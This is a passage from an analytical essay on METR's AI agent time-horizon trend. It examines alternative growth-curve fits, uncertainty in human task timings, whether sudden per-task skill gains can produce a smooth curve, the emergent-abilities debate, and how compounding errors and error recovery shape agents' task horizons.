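The 80% horizons seem to confirm this, but they are not an independent check on the 50% horizons. METR reads both from the same curve, and a curve that is too flat makes the gap between them too large. A commenter under *METR Time Horizons* observed that the 80% horizons stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly, and then returned to their earlier slope after o3. Another noted that Opus 4.6, which looked impressive on the 50% chart, was roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart.

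### Several growth curves fit the same data

The trajectories reanalysis tested whether exponential growth fits the data better than other curves. It used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to score students when some questions are harder than others. Each AI model gets an ability score, and each task gets a difficulty and a measure of how well it separates strong models from weak ones. A task's expected difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, but tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty, whereas METR's formula treats them as equally hard.

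The reanalysis then tried four ways for ability to grow over time. Because the scale is logarithmic, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve means superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. A power law can be either faster or slower than exponential, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted the results from the larger suite about equally well, both overall and when predicting results left out of the fit. They gave very different dates for a one-month 50% horizon:

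| Growth in ability | Average forecast for a one-month horizon | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never reached | – |

The forecasts differ more at longer horizons. The average forecast for reaching a horizon of 125 years is July 2032 if ability grows linearly and December 2029 if it grows quadratically. According to the reanalysis itself, the credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals) are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if the human completion times were known exactly.

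METR, by contrast, reports on its results page that for models from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fits much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth shows no sign of slowing. A commenter with access to METR's methods made a related objection to the reanalysis, that the larger suite contains no models from before 2023 and that some of the four shapes would probably fit the earlier years badly. The commenter guessed that exponential growth and a slightly superexponential power law would fit the whole period best.

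The reanalysis then refitted all four to the combined data, and they still scored about equally well. The fitted power law grew faster than an exponential, which counts against slower growth, at least under that model. The reanalysis also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a certain date, but the data hardly changed the date assumed at the start, so they contained almost no information about whether such a date exists.

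Smooth past growth is hard to use as a rebuttal in practice, because people can agree on every measurement so far and still disagree about whether growth will continue, accelerate or level off, even before they consider an abrupt threshold. The reanalysis attributes this disagreement to people's prior beliefs ("Your priors rule here").

The reanalysis also claimed that METR overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. If tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, an agent might have an 80% chance of success on a typical one-hour task but a lower average chance across all one-hour tasks, because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. The author considers the average more useful for predicting success on a randomly chosen task, and at first thought METR had based its horizons on the typical task instead.

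Commenters who work with METR agreed about the average but disputed the description of METR's method. METR fits its curve to results from easy and hard tasks together, so the variation in difficulty already makes the curve flatter. One of them gave METR's 80% horizon for a model, probably Opus 4.5, as 42 minutes. The reanalysis had about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for the average. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons for recent leading models were twice as long as METR's.

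The statistician suspected that the main difference came from tasks with no human completion times. The reanalysis included researchers' guesses about those tasks, so errors in the guesses were treated as real variation in difficulty and lowered the average. The dispute has little effect on the trend, since using the much lower 80% horizons moved most of the reanalysis's forecasts by only about a year or somewhat more. But it makes the reliability of current agents much less certain than it might appear from the 50% chart.

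### How much the human times matter

ErnestScribbler's robustness check, published on 29 November 2026, dealt with the uncertainty in task lengths, which the trajectories reanalysis had left out. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even if it is based on one or two people's times or on an estimate.

Allowing for that uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so a rate of 131 days would stay between roughly 118 and 144. The intervals for individual models became 14% wider. A consistent error in the human times had a much greater effect. If the people METR timed were consistently too fast or too slow, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. On a 131-day trend, that would shift the whole curve by about five months.

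An error that grew with task length would also change the slope. If GPT-4's horizon were right but Opus 4.5's were too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, there would be about 5.3 or 7.7 doublings between them instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be roughly 160 or 110 days instead of 131.

ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error of this kind, which is that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. The hardest tasks would then look shorter than if the people who did the easier tasks had done them too, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's trend shows. The public data are not enough to check this, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed.

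## How sudden gains in single skills can produce a smooth curve

Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, a smooth horizon curve would not prove that agents' abilities grow smoothly. METR calculates each horizon from results on more than 200 tasks. If agents learn each task suddenly, but learn different tasks at different times, the number of tasks they can do may still rise steadily. Because METR measures task length on a logarithmic scale, that steady rise would appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

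### From a steady gain in tasks to an exponential horizon

The tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 range from about one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the suite consists of 66 software actions that take less than a minute, 157 HCAST tasks and five RE-Bench tasks. The 66 short tasks cover about five doublings, from 1 to 30 seconds, and the other 162 cover about eleven, from one minute to 30 hours. The short tasks therefore average 13 or 14 per doubling and the longer ones 15, so the tasks are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale.

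Suppose that it were perfectly even, and that an agent completed every task up to its horizon and none beyond. If s is the share of tasks the agent completes, D is the number of doublings the suite covers and t₀ is the length of the shortest task, then the horizon is:

h = t₀ × 2^(D × s)

With D at about 16.7, the horizon doubles each time the agent completes another 6% of the tasks, whether it goes from 40% to 46% or from 80% to 86%. If the share of tasks that new models complete rises by the same number of percentage points every year, the horizon grows exponentially. Real agents fail some tasks below their horizon and complete some above it, but if the success curve is symmetrical, these failures and successes roughly cancel out, except when the horizon is close to the shortest or longest tasks in the suite.

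An online critic of the chart recovered the exponential trend using only each model's overall accuracy and the list of task lengths, ignoring which tasks the model had completed. A METR staff member, speaking personally, gave much the same explanation in reply, saying that the task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, that models' raw scores improve roughly linearly, and that longer tasks are harder for models consistently enough for one number to summarise their results.

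Another commenter gave overall accuracy as 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. By the formula above, the five-point gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 should multiply the horizon by 1.8. On the original suite, METR measured horizons of 138 minutes for GPT-5 and 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, a factor of 2.1. The commenter doubted that Opus 4.5 was twice as capable, and pointed out that on a chart of accuracy, the same year would look like a lot of investment for another ten points.

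One of the people who built the benchmark defended measuring task length in doublings. They argued that a complex task usually breaks down into several tasks one level simpler, as getting groceries breaks down into driving to the store, shopping and driving back. The time a person needs therefore grows exponentially with what people intuitively think of as complexity.

The scale helps to explain why growth looks exponential, but a large jump would still be visible. If agents suddenly completed another 30% of the tasks, their horizon would rise by five doublings at once. The scale also doesn't guarantee that the trend continues, because a year in which models completed no new tasks would appear as a flat line. It does make large absolute gains look modest, since going from 10 hours to 20 takes up the same height on the chart as going from one second to two.

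### Nearly four doublings at almost no extra difficulty

METR's success curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the ability of each AI model, and β is a steepness that all 26 models in the data share. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It would be a straight line if METR's assumption were correct, but Nguyen and Fithian required only that it never go down. When f is fitted to the 228 tasks, it is close to a straight line for most task lengths and nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

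To check whether the bend was useful for prediction, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. The spline did better than a logistic curve on all 12 measures they used to score the predictions. A second version that also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty did better on all 12 too. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from around GPT-4's time. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The choice of curve makes almost no difference for the strongest models.

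Going from 2 to 30 minutes is nearly four doublings. If that requires only a small gain in ability, the horizon could rise quickly through that range and then return to its usual pace while ability grew steadily. The dates seem to fit, since GPT-4o had a horizon of 5 minutes in May 2024 and Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, released that December. The frontier therefore crossed most of that range in the same months that the trend visibly steepened.

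But the flat stretch probably didn't cause the steepening in METR's chart, because METR's method doesn't account for it. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the leading models' abilities (α) to fit METR's axis, and the results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). The horizons that Nguyen and Fithian calculated themselves matched less well. So METR's chart, in effect, mostly shows the models' ability.

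Horizons since 2019 are spread so widely that an R² of 0.996 still leaves a typical difference of about 0.3 doublings. The horizon doubled three times between GPT-4o and o1, so ability must have sped up as well. A chart that allowed for the flat stretch would show an even larger jump in 2024.

The spline also has some bearing on the stall-then-jump version of the threshold claim, though Nguyen and Fithian don't discuss this. If tasks above a certain length needed an ability that agents lacked, difficulty should rise unusually fast at that length. The fitted curve has no obvious steep stretch up to 30 hours. This is only moderate evidence against that version, because the spline averages over all 26 models and has few pieces, so it would blur a sudden rise.

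Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty levelled off for tasks longer than a day, horizons could jump without any change in the growth of ability, and if difficulty rose steeply, they could stall.

### Two hundred tasks that each jump once

Suppose a suite has 200 tasks whose lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. Each task has a date on which the best agent goes from always failing it to always succeeding. Two tasks reach their dates every month for 100 months, starting with the shortest.

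A chart of any one task would show a single vertical step. The total rises in a straight line, to 50 tasks after 25 months, 100 after 50 and 200 after 100. That is one percentage point a month, so by the formula above the horizon doubles about every six months, compared with about seven in METR's original estimate. The horizon chart is smooth even though performance on each task improves all at once.

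The dates do not have to be so regular. If each task's date fell at random within the 100 months, the total after 50 months would still be between 93 and 107 about two times in three.

This works only if the tasks jump independently. Suppose instead that 60 of the 200 tasks require an agent to notice and undo its own mistakes, and that no agent can do this until month 50. The other 140 tasks reach their dates steadily, as before. Just before month 50 the best agent completes 70 tasks, and just after it completes 130. The horizon increases 32-fold, and averaging does nothing to hide it. Smaller groups are easier to miss:

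| Tasks that jump together | Gain in share of tasks | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 percentage points | 1.4 |
| 20 | 10 percentage points | 3.2 |
| 60 | 30 percentage points | 32 |

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to just over twice it. With that much uncertainty, nobody would notice a shared jump of six tasks. A jump of 20 tasks would be debatable, and a jump of 60 would be clear.

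A shared ability can also appear suddenly without causing a large jump in the curve if the tasks require other skills too. Suppose that each of the 60 tasks also requires its own separate skill, and that by month 50 agents have only a third of these skills. Then success jumps on 20 tasks at once, and on the other 40 one by one as agents gain the remaining skills. A smooth curve is therefore good evidence that no ability has been the last one missing for many tasks at once. It is weaker evidence against the sudden arrival of an ability that many tasks need along with several others.

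### Skills learned in discrete pieces

Researchers had already met a similar puzzle in the training of language models. A model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its average error, called the loss, falls smoothly as developers use larger models and more data. Yet some abilities seem to appear abruptly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed one explanation for both.

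In their model, knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, or quanta, which a network learns in order of how often they are useful. Suppose that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is now a constant that sets how quickly the frequencies fall. If a network has learned the first n skills, its avoidable loss comes from all the others:

avoidable loss ∝ Σ 1/k^(α+1) for k > n, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α

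As *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains, the key step in the derivation is that a power law in how often skills are used becomes a power law in the loss. If larger networks can hold proportionally more skills, the loss also follows a power law in network size. With α = 1, learning the eleventh skill removes about 9% of the remaining avoidable loss, and learning the 101st removes about 1%. Each skill is still either learned or not, but the drops in loss soon become too small to see.

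Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. They then used a language model's gradients, which indicate how training on an example would change the model, to sort its predictions into skills automatically. They found tentative signs that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the power law the theory requires.

Applying the quantization model to task horizons is an inference, and a smooth loss curve does not guarantee a smooth horizon curve. Frequency in the model means frequency in the training data. An ability such as keeping to a plan for several hours might be rare in training text but necessary for many of METR's long tasks. Learning it would then hardly change the loss but could lengthen the horizon a lot.

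Later work has questioned whether skills are as independent as the averaging argument requires. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with network size, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls during training. The paper compares the quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which networks learn skills in sequence, but does not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling either. If learning one skill makes the next one learnable, a single advance could lead to several others, probably spread out over time.

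More direct evidence that averages hide jumps comes from *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025), which introduced a method for grouping training examples whose loss changes in similar ways. On arithmetic and on English text, the paper found sudden improvements in some groups that the overall loss curve did not show. These improvements occurred while a single model was being trained, whereas METR compares finished models.

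*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a possible case of a shared jump. In a standard version of BERT, an early language model, predictions improved suddenly for contexts of every length at about the same time. When the researchers suppressed a structure the model uses for grammar, the breakthroughs came one after another. But they had fewer saved copies of the standard model from that part of its training, so they warn that separate breakthroughs may only have looked simultaneous. METR has a similar problem, since leading models come out months apart and all the gains between two releases seem to arrive at once.

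Even if many tasks did jump together, the cause would be uncertain. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that a sudden change on a task could come from one reusable computation or from several that a network acquires together, and that we can't tell which from results on the task.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about sudden gains in language models started in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In a passage that *Emergence* (2025) quotes, they describe models that perform at chance level up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples of emergent abilities. If such jumps are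 real, they are a precedent for an agency threshold.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps might be a "mirage" caused by the choice of metric. Many tests give no credit for an answer with even one mistake. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a model has a 70% chance of getting each one right. The whole answer is right only 3% of the time. At 90% per symbol, this rises to 35%, and at 97%, to 74%. Someone who sees only the final scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly, though the model had been improving all along.

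Du and colleagues disagreed. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found that abilities appear when a model's loss reaches a tipping point, even when measured with continuous metrics. They proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size: an ability is emergent if only models with lower loss have it.

A third explanation, reported in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), is that larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt, and that further training makes them better at following instructions. Many seemingly separate emergent abilities could then have the same gradual cause. The debate has continued, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in much smaller models as well.

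METR's pass-or-fail scoring is the kind of metric that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, and it makes results on single tasks look more abrupt than the underlying progress. But this scoring does not seem to explain the faster growth since 2024. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and this remained true when they gave partial credit.

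### Whether METR's tasks jump together

In METR's published task-level results, no large part of the suite improved suddenly at once. Some single tasks show abrupt differences, one small group of tasks improved together, and a period in 2024 is harder to interpret.

As in the example of 200 tasks, an agent usually either can do a task or can't. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that if an agent's repeated runs on a task were independent and the usual success curve were correct, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. This doesn't show how quickly agents go from failing a task to succeeding at it as models improve.

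Different models also tend to complete the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues put the average correlation between models' results at about 0.73. A common order of difficulty is enough to produce this correlation, so it need not come from shared jumps. In the example of 200 tasks, every agent finds the same tasks hardest, yet no large group of tasks jumps at once.

Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four RE-Bench tasks, the small group on which scores did rise together. These tasks make up less than 2% of the suite and mostly reward skill at optimisation, so the gains suggest a jump in a fairly narrow skill.

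The largest candidate for a sudden gain is the twelvefold growth between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. By the formula for evenly spread tasks, this is equivalent to completing about 49 more tasks in nine months. Growth at the 131-day rate would have added about 28. The extra 20 or so could have a common cause, possibly that agents became better at correcting themselves.

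Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and 32 by o1, and sorted them by what went wrong:

| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Mistakes in mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 often got stuck repeating itself and o1 rarely did, which is a large change in one of the abilities that an agency threshold is supposed to involve. Poor planning accounts for a similar share of failures in both models. But the models came out about a year apart, so the comparison can't show whether the drop in repetition was sudden. Since o1 completes more tasks, its failures are on harder ones, and the failure counts don't measure how often either model makes each mistake overall.

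Kwa and colleagues also rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work "messy", such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. If agents had lacked an ability that messy work requires, we would expect their results on the messier tasks to level off and then jump. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but success on both rose at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. The comparison only includes models up to early 2025.

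Results from a much larger collection of tasks are similar. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had 41 language models respond to written tasks from across the US labour market and collected more than 60,000 ratings of the responses from workers with experience of the job. They found mostly "rising tides", meaning broad and gradual improvement, rather than "crashing waves", in which models suddenly become able to do a narrow set of tasks. The leading models of 2025 did better than those of 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length, so there was no particular length at which models suddenly became able to do the tasks.

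They see METR's results as closer to crashing waves, because success falls much more steeply with task length in METR's data than in their own. In their data, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27 when a task takes ten times as long. With the steepness typical of METR's 2025 paper, 0.6 per doubling of task length, they fall by about 2. Even on a curve that steep, average success at a given task length rises slowly. It takes about seven doublings of the time horizon to go from 10% to 90%, which is more than two and a half years at 131 days per doubling.

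The tasks in Mertens and colleagues' study require only a written response, and the researchers kept only those on which, by GPT-4's estimate, a language model could save people at least 10% of their time. A sudden gain in an ability that matters mainly when an agent has to repeatedly act and respond to the results could therefore have little effect on the study's ratings.

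## How errors compound over long tasks, and what error recovery changes

On METR's longer tasks, an agent has to get many steps right in a row and may have to notice and repair the ones it gets wrong. That alone could make the horizon curve smooth. If agents' error rate falls by the same proportion every year, the length of task they can complete grows exponentially, even if no new kind of ability appears.

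### From error rates to horizons

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and a single error ruins the task. If errors at different steps are independent, the agent's chance of completing the task is (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives the 50% horizon in steps:

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e) ≈ ln 2 / e

The approximation works because −ln(1 − e) is very close to e when e is small. An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes 69-step tasks half the time, and cutting the rate to 0.5% raises that length to 138 steps. Since halving a small error rate roughly doubles the horizon, an error rate that falls exponentially produces a nearly straight line on METR's logarithmic chart.

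Once an agent is fairly accurate, a tiny improvement in its accuracy at each step greatly lengthens the tasks it can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws this conclusion from the same compounding of errors that people often cite to argue that long tasks are hopeless. An agent with a horizon of one step has an accuracy of 50% per step. Doubling its horizon takes an accuracy of 71%, and further doublings take 84%, 92% and 96%, so each doubling requires a smaller gain than the last.

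The table applies the formula to METR's estimates, treating each minute of human work as one step:

| Model | 50% horizon | Chance of getting through one more minute of work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 99.9% |

By the measure in the last column, progress nearly stopped after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet the horizon grew twelvefold in the following year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains that the task horizon is a transformation of the error rate, and that either scale may be right, depending on the user. A programmer who checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right more often gains less and less from better models, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A programmer who wants to hand over longer and longer jobs keeps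 gaining.

Fogelson and colleagues also suggest why errors might fall exponentially. A language model's error rate e typically falls as a power law in the amount of computation C used to train it, so e is proportional to C^(−α), where α is a constant. Developers have increased C exponentially over time, so e would fall exponentially over time.

But more computation is probably not the whole explanation. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that under a well-known scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation. For the horizon to double every seven months, training computation would then have to grow 90-fold every seven months, far faster than it has. If compounding errors do explain METR's trend, better training methods and longer reasoning before each action presumably account for much of the improvement.

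### Adding recovery

The simplest model leaves out noticing and correcting mistakes, one of the abilities that an agency threshold is supposed to involve. Suppose the agent repairs a share r of its errors. A step then ruins the task only if the agent makes an error there and fails to repair it, which has probability e(1 − r). The horizon becomes:

n ≈ ln 2 / (e(1 − r))

With a 1% error rate, the formula gives:

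| Share of errors repaired (r) | Unrepaired errors per 10,000 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 69 steps |
| 50% | 50 | 138 steps |
| 90% | 10 | 693 steps |
| 99% | 1 | 6,931 steps |

Raising the share of errors an agent repairs from 90% to 99% lengthens its task horizon by the same factor as raising that share from 0% to 90%, because each change cuts the number of unrepaired errors to a tenth.

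If the share of errors left unrepaired, 1 − r, falls exponentially, the horizon curve is again a straight line. For example, if that share halves every year, r goes from 0% to 50%, 75% and 87.5%, and the horizon doubles every year. If the error rate e also halves every year, the horizon quadruples every year, or doubles every six months, which is close to the seven-month doubling time METR first reported. Agents could therefore go from hardly ever correcting themselves to nearly always doing so without any break in the curve.

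If r follows other paths, the horizon's growth rate changes over time. If r started at 50% and rose by ten percentage points a year, the horizon would grow by a quarter in the first year, a third in the second and a half in the third, and would double in the fourth. In the fifth year r would reach 100% and the formula would put no limit on the horizon, which is one way to arrive at the forecasts that horizons will eventually grow without limit.

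A sudden rise in r, the share of errors the agent repairs, would make the horizon jump. The size of the jump depends on how much the unrepaired share shrinks. A rise in r from 50% to 75% doubles the horizon, while a rise from 75% to 99% multiplies it by 25.

### How often agents repair their errors

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured r in 1,259 recorded runs of agents operating websites and desktop programs. In one run, an agent searching for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar by mistake. It noticed one step later and returned to the airline's site three steps after that. Two language models marked the errors in each run and whether the agent fixed them without help, and three researchers checked the results. The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks,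 but the slowest took 78.

Two of the agents used successive versions of Anthropic's Claude on largely the same desktop tasks. The counts that Duan and colleagues report make it possible to separate two kinds of improvement, making fewer errors and repairing more of them:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per run | 1.93 | 1.01 |
| Share of errors repaired | 45.6% | 65.9% |
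| Unrepaired errors per run | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Unrepaired errors fell by two-thirds, with fewer initial errors contributing a factor of 1.9 and better repair a factor of 1.6. By the formula, the horizon on tasks of this kind should have tripled. On METR's original software tasks, which are quite different, the horizon roughly doubled between these two models, from 59 to 122 minutes. Self-correction therefore seems to have improved substantially over a period when the horizon curve showed no dramatic break. Two models aren't enough to tell whether it improved gradually.

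The same data provide a rough test of the assumption that one unrepaired error ruins a task. Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they repaired every error, 18% of those on which they repaired only some, and 21% of those on which they repaired none. Repairing only some errors was apparently no better than repairing none, as the assumption implies. But agents completed about a fifth of the tasks with unrepaired errors, so such errors do not always ruin a task. Errors may also be easier to repair on tasks that are easier to complete, which would exaggerate the benefit of recovery.

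The value of r also varies between errors. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the earlier repair. The difference could also arise because some types of error are easier to fix.

Smaller models seem to recover much less often. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, recovered from 19% of its erroneous steps on two tests of multi-turn tool use, and corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that contained any. Duan and colleagues used different tasks and counted errors differently, so the 19% and 52% figures are only roughly comparable.

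However, better models do not always correct a larger share of their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a 2025 comparison of three models that tried to correct their own answers without outside feedback. GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model was right 94% of the time and corrected only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct.

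Even so, the strongest model left only about 5% of its answers wrong after correction, compared with about 25% for GPT-3.5. If each answer were a step in a longer task, the strongest model's horizon would be about five times as long as GPT-3.5's, despite its worse record at self-correction. Horizons can therefore keep growing while agents repair a smaller share of their errors.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

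Both formulas assume that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, stays constant throughout the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that METR's data roughly fit this assumption. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, equal to its 50% horizon and measured in human working time.

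On this account, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Kwa and colleagues estimated the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. He did not formally test whether other curves fit better.

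The humans METR timed did not fit a constant hazard. They had about a 50% success rate at an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but he also noted that pooling results from people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change during a task:

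S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and s sets the overall scale. The shape k determines how the hazard changes. It is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and a value of about 0.37 for people. With the 50% horizon held fixed, these shapes imply the following success rates:

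| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Ord notes that k changed little as AI models improved. Horizons grew almost entirely because the scale parameter changed, which lowered the hazard at every point in a task. If a hazard that falls during a task is a sign that an agent can recover and settle in, this would suggest that agents became more reliable overall without becoming more like people in this respect. It would also count against the idea that a new kind of self-correction appeared between 2019 and early 2026.

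Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two differ greatly at high reliability, where the Weibull curve puts 99% horizons at about a twentieth of the length the logistic curve gives. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right.

Ord had raised a more basic problem in a 2025 footnote. The hazard can seem to fall across a collection of tasks even when it is constant within each one. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 160 minutes. The agent will complete 45% of 40-minute tasks. If the hazard were constant across the whole collection, it would complete 20% of 80-minute tasks, but it will complete 36%, because nearly all its successes at that length are on easy tasks.

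Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem affects horizon curves in general. If an agent's 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as is typical in METR's results, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same logistic curve, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. More data of the same kind would not help, since the curves would be identical. Hamilton's values of k therefore do not show that hazards fall within tasks.

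Zhao learns more by using METR's repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The curve for two successes should therefore be METR's usual success curve shifted by one doubling of task length. The shift should be at least one doubling if the hazard falls during a task, because the second hour is then safer than the first, and at most one doubling if the hazard rises.

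For the five strongest models in METR's original data, Zhao estimated shifts of 0.24 to 0.43 doublings, and every 95% interval was below one. These estimates use only pairs of runs from different batches, because runs launched together might fail for the same technical reason. In the larger suite, the main analysis put nine of the ten strongest models below one. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten intervals was entirely below one. No model in either dataset showed clear evidence of a falling hazard.

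The estimates depend on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, including that tasks of different lengths are equally varied in difficulty. Interpreting them as hazards within a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. Without that assumption, a small shift could just mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time it takes a person. AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote and checked the code. Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results, but an independent replication would be useful.

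We would also expect small shifts if agents fail mainly because they lack particular skills. Suppose an agent makes no random errors but cannot do a fraction e of all the steps that tasks might require. The probability that a task with n randomly chosen steps includes none of these is (1 − e)^n, the same formula as for compounding errors. But the agent would succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others, so the shift would be zero. METR's results for GPT-5 partly fit this pattern, since on most tasks near its horizon it either always succeeded or always failed.

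If missing skills are the main cause of failure, a falling e means that agents can do more kinds of step, not that they make fewer mistakes on steps they can already do. The horizon could grow smoothly even if agents gained each skill suddenly, because they would gain different skills at different times, as in the example of 200 tasks. Retrying would help little, because the agent would fail at the same step again.

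### Errors that lead to more errors

Experiments that control the length of a task avoid having to compare different tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge or plan of its own, so the experiment tested only whether it could keep carrying out simple instructions.

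All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns more than half the time. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers. With a completely correct record, most models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so part of the decline came from the length of the text. Adding errors to the record lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. They call this effect, in which a model is more likely to make a mistake when the text contains its earlier mistakes, "self-conditioning". Models with more than 200 billion parameters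 handled long text well but still showed this effect.

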